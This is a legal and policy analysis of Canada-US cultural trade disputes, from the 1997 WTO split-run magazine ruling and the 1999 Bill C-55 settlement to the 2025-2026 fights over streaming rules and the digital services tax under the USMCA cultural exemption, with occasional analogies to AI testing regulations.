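Tariff Code 9958 was an import ban, which GATT's Article XI forbids. Canada defended it under Article XX(d), a general exception for measures "necessary to secure compliance" with a law that is itself consistent with GATT. Canada argued that the ban secured compliance with its income tax rule against deducting the cost of advertisements in foreign magazines. The United States had not challenged that rule.

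Canada had to show that the ban secured compliance with the tax law, that it was necessary for that purpose, and that it met the conditions in the opening words of Article XX, which rule out arbitrary discrimination between countries and disguised trade restrictions. Canada failed on the first requirement. An earlier panel, in a case about European rules on imported parts, had held that "secure compliance" means enforcing the obligations in a law, and that helping to achieve the law's goals is not enough.

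Canada asked the panel not to apply that test rigidly. It agreed that the test made sense for an ordinary regulation, where obeying the rule achieves its aim. But the deduction was an incentive, meant to steer advertising towards Canadian magazines. If split-runs could enter freely, many of their advertisers would be foreign companies that paid no Canadian income tax, so the incentive would not affect them. Canada saw the ban and the tax rule as a single package.

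The panel rejected this argument. If a shared goal were enough, a government could justify almost any breach of GATT by pointing to a lawful measure with the same purpose. The panel gave the example of a ban on imported alcohol, which might share an objective with a law against drunk driving but would not be a way of enforcing that law unless the country also banned alcohol at home. Because the panel found that Canada's import ban did not secure compliance, it did not consider whether the ban was necessary or met Article XX's opening conditions. Canada did not appeal the finding.

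The same distinction would apply to an AI rule. If a country required developers to have their models tested and barred imports of devices containing untested models, Article XX(d) might excuse the import ban because it enforces the testing requirement. If the country instead barred all foreign models to make AI safer generally, Article XX(d) would not excuse the ban, just as it did not excuse Canada's. The country would need a different exception, such as the one for protecting life or health.

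### A tax on magazines or on advertising?

Canada defended the 80% tax mainly by arguing that GATT did not apply. It said a publisher sells a good to readers and a service to advertisers, and that the tax fell on the service because Canada calculated it from advertising fees and charged it to the seller of the advertising. Canada had made no GATS commitments on advertising, so it argued that it owed foreign publishers no national treatment in that sector.

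GATT's national treatment duty covers taxes that fall "indirectly" on imported products. Canada read "indirectly" as covering taxes on inputs, such as the raw materials or labour used to make a car. It argued that advertising was not an input to a magazine, since a publisher sells it separately to a different customer.

Canada also argued that a US victory would amount to an "unnegotiated concession". American magazines already entered Canada freely in the form in which Americans bought them, so a victory would not let in more of them. It would give the United States access to the Canadian advertising market, which Canada had declined to open when it negotiated its GATS schedule. Canada pointed out that the USTR's 1995 survey of trade barriers had listed the magazine rules under services. The 1996 survey listed them under import policies.

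The United States replied that a government could use Canada's reasoning to escape GATT whenever it liked. It could tax the rental of foreign cars, or charge a room tax at hotels built with imported materials, and call each a tax on services. The Canadian tax applied to each issue of a magazine, and Parliament had named it a tax on split-run periodicals. Canadian ministers had also described it that way until the case began.

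The panel doubted that the tax was really about advertising, since Canada had no comparable rule for other media. It found that Canada's argument would not help even if it were correct, because a government can owe duties under GATT and GATS at once. The WTO agreements together bind every member, and nothing in them ranks either GATT or GATS above the other. The negotiators had written rules for conflicts between some of the agreements but none for these two. The panel thought overlaps between goods and services "inevitable" and expected technology to bring more of them.

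The Appellate Body reached the same result in a narrower ruling. It held that the tax clearly applied to a good, because a magazine's editorial and advertising content may each resemble services but together make a physical product. The tax also supported the import ban, and Canada accepted that the ban was a measure on goods. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that duties under GATT and GATS can exist side by side and that neither overrides the other. It declined to rule on how far the two agreements overlap, because both governments had said the question was irrelevant to the appeal.

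Canada had avoided obligations on advertising services by making no GATS commitment, but it lost because its measure also affected magazines, which are goods. The same could happen with AI, because a government that leaves AI services out of its GATS schedule would still have GATT obligations if it required testing of robots or medical devices that contain AI models.

The ruling is weaker authority for an AI model that customers use only online, because nobody disputed that a printed magazine is a good. The closest parallel was *Sports Illustrated Canada*, which Time Warner printed in Canada from electronic files. The United States accepted that this magazine fell outside its claim, because it was not an imported product. The case therefore concerned split-runs that publishers might print in the United States and ship to Canada, although none existed because of the import ban.

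### Which magazines compete with one another

Article III deals with taxes in two sentences. The first forbids a higher tax on imported products than on "like" domestic ones, and panels read "like" narrowly. The second covers the wider group of "directly competitive or substitutable" products. For these, a complainant must also show that the country taxes imported and domestic goods differently and that the difference protects domestic production.

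The United States relied mainly on the first sentence of GATT Article III:2. Canada responded by comparing an issue of *Maclean's* with an issue of *Time Canada*. Almost every article in *Maclean's* dealt with Canada, apart from about 8 pages of international news out of 88. In *Time Canada*, 2 of the 21 letters came from Canadian sources, and a travel item on Montreal was about an exhibition on an American landscape architect. Canada argued that readers paid for content, so these were different products.

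The United States said that the tax did not depend on what a magazine was about. A science magazine with no Canadian articles escaped the tax if its publisher sold it only in Canada, but the same magazine would be taxed if it also had a foreign edition with one different advertisement. The United States submitted two trade magazines as its own example, the American *Pulp & Paper* and the unrelated *Pulp & Paper Canada*, which covered much the same subjects for comparable readers.

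The panel ignored this evidence and built a hypothetical case from *Harrowsmith Country Life*, a Canadian-owned magazine that had closed its American edition because of the tax. It imagined that the publisher printed the Canadian edition in the United States and shipped it home. The Canadian edition would owe the tax while the American edition existed, but an almost identical issue would owe nothing once the American edition closed. From this the panel concluded that split-runs and other magazines "can be like products", and it treated that as enough to find that they were.

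Both governments told the Appellate Body that the panel's example was wrong. Both issues were imports, so they could not show how an import compared with a domestic magazine, and they could never have been on sale at the same time. The Appellate Body added that the panel had found only that imported and domestic magazines "can be" like products, then concluded that they "are". It reversed the finding but could not decide the question itself, because the panel had not analysed the facts in enough depth.

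Canada said that this should end the matter, since nobody had appealed on the second sentence and the panel had made no findings under it. The Appellate Body went ahead anyway, reasoning that the two sentences formed one continuous test and that the panel report contained enough facts. It cannot send a case back to a panel, so the main American complaint would otherwise have gone undecided. Canada's objection still has some force. Whether two magazines compete is largely a question of fact, and the Appellate Body was the first to answer it, so Canada could not appeal the answer.

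The Appellate Body drew its facts mostly from Canada's own account. Canada had described fierce competition with foreign magazines on newsstands, and its task force had called American magazines "a close substitute". Canada's economist, Leigh Anderson, thought them reasonable substitutes for advertisers but often very poor ones for readers. The Appellate Body answered that the second sentence of Article III:2 of the GATT does not require perfect substitutes. Canada also argued that foreign and domestic magazines did not compete directly, because their market shares had barely moved in thirty years. The Appellate Body gave this little weight because Canada had protected its magazines throughout that period.

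The Appellate Body concluded that imported split-runs compete directly with Canadian magazines in the same segment of the market. It found that the newsmagazines *Time*, *Time Canada* and *Maclean's* compete with one another despite the Canadian content of *Maclean's*, but not with a gardening magazine.

The other two questions were easier. Canada taxed split-runs at 80% and Canadian magazines with original content at nothing, a gap the Appellate Body called "beyond excessive, indeed, it is prohibitive". To decide whether the tax protected Canadian production, the Appellate Body looked at the tax's size, design and effects, and at what ministers had said. Michel Dupuy, the heritage minister, had told a Senate committee that Canada "must protect ourselves against split-runs", particularly American ones. A minister who promotes an AI testing law as a way to help local developers could give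 a future complainant similar evidence.

The tax had led *Sports Illustrated* to stop printing in Canada and export from the United States. Canada argued that replacing domestic production with imports was the opposite of protectionism, but the Appellate Body listed the move as evidence of protection. Its reading fits Article III, which requires a comparison between imported split-runs and Canadian magazines that were not split-runs. Although Canadian printers lost work, the tax removed a competitor to Canadian magazine publishers.

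### The postal subsidy

Canada defended its commercial postal rates by arguing that Canada Post set them as a business, without government direction. The panel disagreed, because the government owned the corporation and could order it to change its prices. The panel also saw no reason why a profit-maximising carrier would charge by a magazine's nationality. Canada did not appeal this point.

The funded rates were harder to judge because Article III does not prevent "the payment of subsidies exclusively to domestic producers". The United States accepted that Canada could pay its publishers directly but objected that the money went to Canada Post. The panel sided with Canada, finding that Canada Post kept none of the benefit. It also noted that the United States had treated Canada Post as part of the government when challenging the commercial rates but as a separate recipient when challenging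 the subsidy.

The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding that the subsidy exception covered Canada's funded postal rates, so Canada did worse on appeal. It saw no reason to treat a cut in postal rates differently from a cut in a product tax, which earlier panels had refused to count as a subsidy payment. It read the exception as covering only subsidies that involve spending government revenue. This is the least convincing part of its report. Both governments agreed that the funded rates involved a payment of subsidies, and Canadian Heritage did spend revenue on them. The Appellate Body distinguished paying producers from making their products cheaper to deliver, but it explained only briefly why money that passed through Canada Post did not count as paying producers.

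Canada argued that the difference was purely administrative, since direct payments would give publishers the same advantage over foreign rivals. The United States said that direct payments are more visible to the public and harder to disguise. This argument supports the rule, but it also confirms that Canada lost on the method of payment and could lawfully have given its publishers the same amount directly.

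### What happened to the NAFTA exemption

Canada did not plead its NAFTA cultural exemption as a defence, and neither the panel nor the Appellate Body interpreted it. Their two reports do not mention NAFTA, either in the governments' arguments or in the findings. They therefore do not support the many accounts that say the WTO overrode the exemption.

This is partly because the Dispute Settlement Body had told the panel to examine the complaint in the light of the WTO agreements that the United States had cited, and NAFTA is not one of them. Canada could perhaps have argued that its separate bargain with the United States should influence how the panel read GATT, but the exemption's wording would have helped little, since it limits only the duties in the North American agreements.

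The ruling therefore did not change the exemption's legal force. In January 1997, Keith Kelly, director of the Canadian Conference of the Arts, correctly told *Maclean's* that the Americans could "step around" the exemption. To prevent that, Canada would have needed a cultural exemption in GATT or an American promise not to bring cultural cases to the WTO.

The panel examined only whether specific measures complied with GATT and did not rule on whether a country may protect its culture. It ended its findings by stressing that a member's ability "to take measures to protect its cultural identity was not at issue". In its discussion of the import ban, it said it was judging the instruments, not the policy behind them.

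### Was the ruling fair to Canada?

Canadian publishers and artists thought the panel's reassurance meant little. Catherine Keachie, president of the Canadian Magazine Publishers Association, told *Maclean's* that it would be "a kind of death blow" to the industry if the government gave up its policy. Robert Lewis, the editor-in-chief of *Maclean's*, said that if foreign publications took more of a limited pool of advertising, he would have less money to send reporters on Canadian stories. Others feared for broadcasting and books. William Merkin, a former American trade negotiator, expected Washington to use the precedent to press Canada on other cultural rules.

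A broader criticism is that trade law has no category for goods that matter for more than their commercial value. An article in the Canadian Parliamentary Review uses the split-run case to argue that culture is a "special" commodity. Devlin, in *Canada and International Trade in Culture*, finds shortcomings in the national identity argument but concludes that it can still justify cultural protection as trade becomes freer. The case partly supports the critics, because once the Appellate Body had decided that *Time* and *Maclean's* compete, the test did not allow it to weigh the value of Canadian reporting against the harm to *Time*.

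The ruling's defenders have a good point about the design of the tax. Canada said it was protecting original Canadian content, yet the law contained no test for Canadian content. Magazines with none could escape the tax, while the Canadian edition of *Harrowsmith Country Life* would have owed it even if Canadians had produced every article. The rate was also far higher than was needed to offset cheap editorial content. The United States warned that if a government could demand "original" products for its own market, it could do the same with cars or shoes and deprive foreign producers of the benefits of scale.

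Ron Atkey, a former Canadian minister who lobbied for Time Warner, told *Maclean's* it was "an overstatement to say this is a terrible blow". He pointed to the postal subsidies, which the panel had approved, and to the tax rule on advertising deductions. The Appellate Body reversed that approval five months later. The tax rule survived because the United States had not challenged it.

The defenders seem to have the better case on the design of the measures, but the critics' argument about Canada's negotiating position is stronger. Canada had obtained an exemption in one agreement and withheld a commitment in another, and neither step protected rules that it had reason to think were safe. Sheila Copps, the heritage minister, had promised in January not to "take this sitting down". After the appeal, she said that Canada would look for new ways to pursue its cultural policy that were consistent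 with the ruling (Los Angeles Times, 1997).

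## Canada's second magazine law and the 1999 settlement

The two governments agreed that Canada would have fifteen months, until 30 October 1998, to comply with the ruling. Because Canada had promised to comply, USTR closed its Section 301 investigation in September 1997 but kept monitoring what Canada did. By the deadline Canada had ended the import ban, repealed the 80% excise tax and changed its postal rates and postal subsidy, according to USTR's *Report on Trade Expansion Priorities Pursuant to Executive Order 13116* (1999). Three weeks earlier Copps had introduced a replacement, Bill C-55. No tribunal ruled on it, because the United States threatened retaliation and the two governments settled.

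### Moving the rule from goods to services

The excise tax had failed because it applied to magazines, which are goods. Canada had made no GATS commitment on advertising services, so the government wrote the Foreign Publishers Advertising Services Act, which regulated the sale of advertising and placed no restriction on the magazine itself. The Library of Parliament's summary, *Bill C-55*, interpreted the word "services" in the title as preparation for a challenge under trade law.

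The main clause barred foreign publishers from supplying "advertising services directed at the Canadian market" to Canadian advertisers. The *Foreign Publishers Advertising Services Act* (Minister of Justice, 1999) defines these services as space in a magazine combined with access to a target market of consumers. The ban applied when those consumers were mainly in Canada. Foreign magazines could still enter untaxed, and Canadian companies could still advertise in *The Economist*, whose readers are worldwide. But an American publisher could no longer sell Canadian companies advertising space in a Canadian edition.

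A corporation that broke the law risked a fine of up to C$250,000, plus an amount equal to what it had earned from the offence. The law treated a sale made abroad as if it had taken place in Canada, so a publisher could not avoid the law by signing contracts in New York.

The law exempted any magazine that had lawfully sold such advertising in the previous year, which in practice meant *Time*. The first draft limited *Time* to the amount of advertising it had sold in that year. Time Warner considered suing Canada under NAFTA's Chapter 11, on the grounds that the limit expropriated its Canadian business and that the cultural exemption was not necessarily a complete defence. A parliamentary committee removed the limit in December 1998, so no tribunal ruled on that argument either.

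### Would the law have survived a new WTO case?

Copps maintained that the law respected Canada's trade obligations. The United States disagreed, and USTR predicted in its March 1999 survey, *Foreign Trade Barriers*, that the law would have effects similar to those of the old measures. In *The Summer of Our (Canadian) Content*, a paper for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, Schwanen (1998) had warned against a related idea, taxing advertisers instead of publishers, before the government chose its design. The Appellate Body had treated advertising as a physical part of a magazine, so Schwanen thought that penalising advertising only in foreign magazines would invite another case.

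Naqvi's *Bill C-55 and International Trade Law* (*Ottawa Law Review*, 1999–2000) describes how that case might have gone. The United States could have asked the original panel to decide whether Canada had really complied, a procedure meant to take 90 days. Canada would have objected that Bill C-55 was a new measure and needed a new case. That objection would have been hard to sustain, because Canada had spent more than a year looking for a substitute for the old rules.

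On the substance, Canada could have repeated its argument that applying GATT to advertising would defeat the purpose of its decision not to make commitments in that sector. It could have added that people buy magazines for the articles, so a lack of Canadian advertisements did not put a foreign magazine at a disadvantage as a product.

The Appellate Body had made the first argument harder to defend in September 1997, in a dispute over the European Union's banana imports. It said that some measures affect only goods, some affect only services, and some involve a service supplied together with a particular good. A panel can examine the third kind under both agreements, looking at the effect on the good under GATT and the effect on the service under GATS. Advertising space printed in a magazine closely fits the third kind.

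Canadian officials also gave the United States useful evidence. Michael Wernick, a senior official at Canadian Heritage, told a House of Commons committee that the test was whether the "vehicle" carrying the advertisement was aimed mainly at Canadian consumers. "It's not the ad itself," he said. The law did not apply if a Canadian maker of fishing lures bought a page in a magazine for the whole North American market, but the publisher committed an offence if the company bought the same page in an edition meant for Canada.

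Naqvi concludes that a panel would probably have found a breach of GATT's national treatment rule, because Canadian magazines could carry advertising aimed at Canadians and imported ones could not. That seems right, but the rule on internal sale and use only requires imports to be treated as well as "like" domestic products. The United States would therefore also have had to prove that split-runs and Canadian magazines were alike, a question the Appellate Body had left open in 1997. Naqvi's claim that the law also amounted to an import quota is weaker, since a publisher could ship as many copies as it wanted.

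### The threat of retaliation

The United States threatened to retaliate without waiting for a legal ruling on the bill. On 30 October 1998 the US Trade Representative, Charlene Barshefsky, said the United States would respond to the bill's passage into law by "withdrawing benefits of equivalent commercial effect". Canadian newspapers reported in January 1999 that the United States planned to block Canadian steel, textiles and clothing, wood and plastics. Other reports mentioned dairy products, wheat, hockey equipment and telecommunications. Steel was a pointed choice because Copps represented part of Hamilton, a steelmaking city.

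Estimates of the cost to Canada ranged from C$350 million or less to C$4 billion. The Library of Parliament's summary called the situation at the start of 1999 a "phony war", because the US government had put no plan in writing and said it would decide once the bill had passed.

The available figures support only the bottom of that range. Naqvi puts Canadian magazine sales at US$846 million in 1991–92, with 65% of revenue coming from advertising, which gives about US$550 million of advertising. Schwanen reports the Canadian industry's prediction that split-runs would take a third of that advertising, or roughly US$180 million. These numbers come from different years, and publishers had a reason to exaggerate the danger. Even so, C$4 billion of retaliation would have cost Canada several times the annual sales of its magazine industry.

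Barshefsky's phrase, "equivalent commercial effect", came from the retaliation clause in the cultural exemption. USTR used it again in April 1999, when it promised "action of an equivalent commercial effect" if talks failed. Neither statement named NAFTA. The United States never formally invoked the clause, and it kept the WTO, NAFTA and Section 301 all available. Naqvi notes that the clause offered the fastest route because it required no ruling first.

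The two governments also disagreed about whether the clause covered this law. When Canada implemented NAFTA, it stated that the United States could retaliate only against measures that would have breached the 1988 agreement, and not in areas that only NAFTA covered. The US Senate Finance Committee wrote in 1993 that the United States could respond "aggressively" whenever Canada discriminated against American cultural industries. An American commentator argued that Canada's reading would let it use its own definitions to avoid almost any obligation.

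The word "exclusively" in NAFTA's Annex 2106 supports Canada's position. Naqvi accepts that the 1988 agreement did not cover advertising services, so on Canada's reading Bill C-55 gave the United States no right to retaliate. Johnson's analysis of the services that agreement left out supports the same conclusion.

But this defence depended on the bill being a services measure. The 1988 agreement also required national treatment for goods, under a rule taken from GATT. If a panel had found that the bill restricted magazines as goods, the bill would have breached the 1988 agreement too, but for the exemption, and the United States would have had the right to retaliate even on Canada's reading. Canada's position under both the WTO agreements and NAFTA therefore depended on the same disputed claim.

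### The terms of the settlement

Canada and the United States announced an agreement in principle in late May 1999, while Bill C-55 was before the Senate, and exchanged letters on 3 June. In USTR's *Canada Magazines Agreement* (1999), the United States promised to take no action against the bill under the WTO agreements, NAFTA or Section 301. In return, Canada amended the bill and relaxed two other policies.

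| Subject | Before the settlement | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising aimed at Canadians in foreign magazines | Bill C-55 would ban it, except in magazines that already sold it | Allowed up to 12% of an issue's advertising revenue, rising to 15% after 18 months and 18% after three years |
| New foreign-owned magazine businesses in Canada | Canada did not approve new titles | Up to 51% foreign ownership after 90 days and 100% after a year, if a review finds a net benefit to Canada |
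| Tax deduction for companies that advertise to Canadians | Only for advertisements in Canadian publications | Full deduction if at least 80% of the editorial content is original, half if less, whoever owns the magazine |

Canada applied the percentage limit to each issue and measured it by advertising space. A foreign magazine with 50 pages of advertisements could aim 6 of them at Canadians in the first period and 9 after three years. A publisher that wanted more had to set up a business in Canada and promise a "substantial" level of original editorial content. Foreign companies still could not buy Canadian-owned magazines.

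Content counted as original if a Canadian produced it, or if the publisher created it for the Canadian market and did not print it in any edition abroad. An American journalist's article could therefore qualify. The Privy Council Office's summary, *Amendments to Bill C-55* (1999), describes the requirement as "majority Canadian content", but the agreement requires only a "substantial" level. According to Naqvi, Canada took "substantial" to mean a majority, and the United States rejected this reading.

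The tax change reduced the advantage that Canadian magazines had in selling advertising space. For example, a company taxed at 40% that spent C$10,000 on an advertisement saved C$4,000 if it could deduct the whole cost. Under the old rule, it saved that sum by advertising in a Canadian magazine and nothing by advertising in a foreign one. Under the new rule, it could save C$2,000 by advertising in a foreign magazine with no original content, which halved the Canadian magazine's advantage.

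The United States had not challenged this tax rule or Canada's limits on foreign ownership at the WTO. Canada made concessions on both to keep part of a law that the WTO might have ruled against. The 1997 ruling had not required these concessions, which the United States won by threatening retaliation.

The agreement left the legal questions open. Neither government could use it against the other's WTO or NAFTA arguments about the nature of the law. If one government thought the other had broken the agreement, it could withdraw in writing, and 90 days later both would regain their earlier rights. The United States could then have brought the case it had put aside. The settlement is therefore weak evidence that regulating a service can keep a rule outside GATT, and it set no precedent on the scope of the retaliation clause.

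### From restriction to subsidy

Canada also promised its publishers public money to help them adjust. This aid became the Canada Magazine Fund, which helped pay for Canadian editorial content. A year earlier, Schwanen had recommended moving toward subsidies, which GATT permits when they are paid directly to domestic producers. Schwanen suggested paying magazines according to their number of readers, to limit political influence over what they printed. Another proposal was to let publishers bid for cheaper postage that the government had bought from Canada Post.

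A subsidy moves the cost of the policy to taxpayers. The ban had burdened foreign publishers, who lost sales, and Canadian advertisers, who lost places to advertise. Copps accepted in the Commons that the subsidy would "cost something".

A subsidy could achieve much of what the magazine restrictions had aimed at, because the government wanted more Canadian writing in print and could pay for it. Subsidies are a poorer substitute for an AI safety rule. A government can fund its own model testing, but this does not oblige a foreign developer to hand over a model or delay releasing one that fails.

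### Three accounts of who gained

The Privy Council Office presented the deal as a breakthrough, saying that the United States had accepted "in writing" for the first time that a government can use its laws to protect culture. This is partly true. The agreement lets Canada consider its cultural policy when it reviews foreign investments in magazines, but the United States made no general statement of principle.

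Copps told the Commons on 9 June that the WTO ruling had given the Americans all of Canada's magazine advertising market and that the settlement left them 18%, so Canada had recovered 82% (openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #241 of the 36th Parliament, 1st Session*). She misread the agreement, because the 18% limit applied to each issue of each foreign magazine. The American share of the whole market depended on how many magazines used that allowance, and publishers that invested in Canada under the new rules faced no limit.

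Sergio Marchi, the trade minister, made a more modest case to Maclean's (1999). He said that if the talks had collapsed, exporters would have "heaped a lot of pressure on the government", and Canada might have had to negotiate in the middle of a trade war.

Canadian publishers saw the deal as a defeat. A senior industry representative called it a "complete and utter cave-in" in remarks to the *National Post*, which an opposition MP read out in the same debate. The representative argued that few American magazines would want more than 18% Canadian advertising, so few would have to produce Canadian content. Federal officials privately told *Maclean's* that the weaker tax advantage would almost certainly put a few magazines out of business. The original bill had also had opponents in Canada. Advertisers had threatened to challenge it as a breach of free speech, and *Time Canada* denied that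 split-runs undercut Canadian titles, saying it charged 9% more for advertising than the other major newsmagazines.

The American account focuses on commerce, with a guide for exporters from the US Commerce Department's Enforcement and Compliance unit describing "significantly increased opportunities" for foreign publishers to earn advertising revenue in Canada.

In the settlement, the United States accepted a limit on advertising that a WTO panel would probably have ruled against, and Canada accepted changes to tax and investment rules that no panel had examined. The publishers' complaint is fair if the settlement is compared with the ban that Copps had promised. The limit was better than what Canada could probably have defended at the WTO, but Canada obtained it only after the United States threatened Canadian industries that had nothing to do with magazines. The act was still in force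 in December 2025, with the 18% limit unchanged.

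## Canadian streaming rules and the digital services tax under the USMCA exemption

Canada and the United States settled the magazine dispute without a ruling on NAFTA's cultural exemption. Two decades later they wrote a new version of the exemption into the USMCA, and their next long dispute concerned online platforms and streaming services such as Netflix and Spotify. Between June 2025 and July 2026 Canada gave up a tax on digital platforms and its plan to make foreign streamers pay for Canadian programmes, but it refused to drop a rule that would make streamers show those programmes prominently. The two governments disagree about how much that refusal contributed to the collapse of their trade talks in August 2026.

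### How Article 32.6 differs from the NAFTA text

The USMCA took effect on 1 July 2020. Article 32.6, in the chapter *Exceptions and General Provisions* (2023), lists the same five lines of business as the 1988 agreement and says that the USMCA "does not apply" to a Canadian measure "with respect to a cultural industry". Tariff obligations still apply, as does an annex on television programming that deals mainly with Super Bowl advertising and American home-shopping channels.

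| | 1988 agreement, as carried into NAFTA | USMCA, Article 32.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Canada and its partner alike | Canada; the United States and Mexico may treat Canadian goods, services and content the same way |
| Duties that still apply | Four provisions | Tariffs and the programming annex |
| Digital trade | No chapter on it | The exemption covers the whole chapter |
| Retaliation | Measures of equivalent commercial effect | The same |
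| Review of retaliation | Not specified, so lawyers disagreed | A USMCA panel, limited to two questions |

The USMCA's digital trade chapter forbids a government to treat a digital product, such as a video, less favourably because it comes from another USMCA country. The exemption still lets Canada favour Canadian films online. But the United States may retaliate against exempted measures that the agreement would otherwise forbid, so each obligation the negotiators added to the USMCA also widened that right.

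Johnson counts this as a loss for Canada. The "double carve-out" of the 1988 agreement is gone, and Canada's only cultural reservation in the USMCA concerns the ownership of telecommunications companies. The one gain Johnson sees is that the USMCA exempts provincial measures that already existed when it took effect, so they cannot trigger retaliation.

The rules on disputes over retaliation are new. If Canada thinks an American response is excessive, it must take the dispute to a USMCA panel, and may go elsewhere only if it cannot get a panel within 90 days of asking for consultations. Under the older text, it could have gone straight to the WTO if a retaliatory tariff exceeded the American WTO limit. The panel may decide only whether Canada's measure concerns a cultural industry and whether the American response is of equivalent commercial effect.

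That list omits whether the Canadian measure would otherwise have breached the agreement. Johnson assumed in 2020 that Canada could put this point to a panel, but the wording seems to rule it out. Canada's best reply would be that retaliation against a lawful measure falls outside Article 32.6, so the article's limits on the panel do not apply. If a government copied this text into an exemption for AI safety rules, its trading partner could retaliate against a testing rule that breached no obligation, and a panel might be able to review only the size of the retaliation.

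The special forum applies only to retaliation, so the United States can still take a Canadian cultural measure to the WTO, as it did in 1996. Its case against streaming rules would be weaker, though, because they involve no printed product and Canada has made no GATS commitment that covers them.

American politicians have also questioned whether the exemption covers streaming. In March 2026 House Republicans introduced the Protecting American Streaming and Innovation Act, whose findings call the treaty's wording a "legacy definition" built around traditional publishing, recordings and broadcasting (Geist 2026, *The Online Streaming Act in Jeopardy*). Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thinks this argument should alarm anyone who regarded the exemption as settled law. Canada's cultural organisations maintain in CDCE's *Consulting Canadians on the operation of the Canada-United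 States-Mexico Agreement* that the definition is technologically neutral. They also want the retaliation clause removed.

The text supports the Canadian organisations' reading, because it covers the "distribution, sale, or exhibition of film or video recordings" without naming a medium. If streaming fell outside the exemption, as the American side argues, the United States would have no right under Article 32.6 to retaliate at once and would first have to win an ordinary panel ruling. The House bill avoids this problem by relying on Section 301. It would order the USTR to open an investigation within 30 days and, if the USTR found against Canada, give Canada 180 days to change its law before sanctions became mandatory.

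### The digital services tax

Canada's digital services tax was 3% of the revenue that large online companies earned from Canadian users through advertising, online marketplaces, social media and the sale of user data. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to suspend trade negotiations over it. Canada rescinded the tax days later, just before the first payments were due (Geist 2026, *Culture Off the Table?*).

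The cultural exemption almost certainly did not cover the digital services tax, although Canadian politicians often group the tax with cultural policy. *Culture change* (Collins, 2026) reports that after the talks collapsed in 2026, Yves-François Blanchet, leader of the Bloc Québécois, called for the tax's return along with the streaming payments. The exemption protects measures concerning publishers, broadcasters and distributors of film and music, and the tax fell on other kinds of business. Some of the companies that owed it, such as Amazon, also sell books and films, but a panel would be unlikely to accept that as enough, because Canada could then exempt almost any law that applied to Amazon.

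The treaty's separate article on taxation, Article 32.3, gave Canada only partial protection. It exempts taxes from the agreement but keeps several duties in force, including national treatment for services. It also exempts a new tax that is aimed at "equitable or effective" taxation and does not discriminate arbitrarily. Canada could have argued that its digital services tax met this test, but it withdrew the tax before any panel ruled.

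The concession brought Canada little. Stephens, a Canadian commentator on trade and copyright, writes in *The Recent CRTC Decision on US Streamers and CUSMA* that talks resumed for a few weeks, until the United States broke them off again over the Ontario government's television advertisements against tariffs. Stephens concludes that Canada should not make concessions just to start negotiations. Geist instead concludes that Canada should have made the tax part of a wider negotiation, as Britain did with its own.

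### The streaming payments

The Online Streaming Act of 2023 brought foreign streaming services under Canadian broadcasting law, and so under the CRTC, the regulator that had removed Country Music Television. In June 2024 the CRTC ordered large services to pay 5% of their Canadian revenue into funds that support Canadian programmes and news. According to Law's *Letter from a Canadian*, the payments would have come to about C$200 million a year.

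Apple, Spotify and Amazon went to court, arguing that the payment was a tax the CRTC had no power to impose. The Canadian arm of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios and Netflix, also went to court, objecting to the 1.5 percentage points reserved for local news because its members do not produce any. The courts put the payments on hold during the appeal, and foreign streamers have never made them (Appleton 2026, *They Already Had Almost Everything*).

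On 21 May 2026 the CRTC raised the total to 15% for video services earning more than C$100 million a year in Canada. Law describes this as 6.5% in cash and 8.5% in spending on Canadian programmes, and Geist as the original 5% plus a new 10% spending requirement. In *From Levy to Liability* (2026), Geist adds that at least 30% of the required programme spending had to go to productions in which a Canadian broadcaster or independent producer owned most of the copyright. Streamers therefore had to finance some programmes they could not control.

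The decision came six weeks before the USMCA's first formal review. The USTR's 2026 trade agenda had already named the Online Streaming Act and dairy as main issues for the review. On 3 June the Canadian government announced that it would have the CRTC reverse the 15% rule, and promised about C$600 million a year in public money instead. Law notes that Prime Minister Mark Carney had met privately with the head of Netflix a week earlier. On 17 July the Department of Justice told the Federal Court of Appeal that the government would also drop the original 5%.

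Canada moved the cost of its policy from foreign companies to its taxpayers, as it had in the 1999 magazine settlement. If 5% was worth C$200 million, the 15% rule would have cost the streamers roughly C$600 million.

The day before the reversal, Stephens had said that retreating would be a tactical mistake. Stephens judged the actual decision more kindly in *The CRTC Streaming Announcement, and CUSMA*, because the government had kept the Act and could still bargain with it. In *‘Nothing further to report’*, Legree (2026) reports that a September court filing showed the government still meant to remove the payments, even though the trade talks had failed by then. But on 9 November Marc Miller, the culture minister, insisted that streamers would eventually pay their fair share, without giving a date, according to Van Dyk (2026) in *Culture minister insists Canada will eventually force streaming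 giants to pay*.

### The prominence rule

Canada kept a different part of the CRTC's framework, the duty to make Canadian programmes "discoverable". Under the CRTC's definition, a service must make them available and visible even to people who are not looking for them. Netflix already has a button that leads to Canadian titles, but the new duty would also put them among the suggestions in each genre, as Stephens explains in *How Did Content Discoverability Become a Third-Rail Issue for Canada-US Trade Talks?* The CRTC has not yet decided how services must do this, so Canada was defending the power to make a rule that did not yet bind anyone. On 26 August 2026 the CRTC said it would go ahead with proceedings to settle the details, according to Karadeglija (2026) in *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes*.

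Geist sees a shift in Canadian policy here. The government was willing to trade away mandatory payments, which the cultural sector had long treated as central, but it kept its power over how platforms distribute and promote programmes. One practical reason may be that the government could replace the payments from its own budget. Subsidising producers cannot replace a prominence rule, because the streamer still decides what appears on the screen. Subsidies cannot replace mandated evaluations of AI models either.

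### Do the streaming rules need the exemption?

Canadian commentators disagree about whether the streaming rules breach the USMCA, and therefore about whether Canada would need Article 32.6 to defend them.

Geist thinks the 15% rule breached Article 14.10, which bans "performance requirements". These are conditions on a foreign investment, such as a minimum level of domestic content or a preference for local suppliers. Geist's nearest precedent is a NAFTA claim by Mobil and Murphy Oil. Newfoundland had required offshore oil companies to spend a fixed share of their revenue on research in the province. The tribunal found a breach and ordered Canada to pay about $17 million in damages plus interest. If Geist is right, Canada would have to rely on the cultural exemption, and the United States could then match the cost of the streaming rule with tariffs on goods such as lumber or steel.

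Stephens and Law think the rules do not breach USMCA. Stephens argues that streaming is a cross-border service, so it falls under the services chapter, which mainly requires national treatment. Stephens adds that foreign streamers are treated better than their Canadian competitors. Law notes that large Canadian broadcasters must put 25% of their revenue into Canadian programming, while the CRTC set 15% for streamers. The legislation also requires less of streamers in hiring Canadian talent and crews. Law accepts that some individual rules, such as the original contribution to local news, were harder on streamers, but argues that national treatment depends on the rules as a whole.

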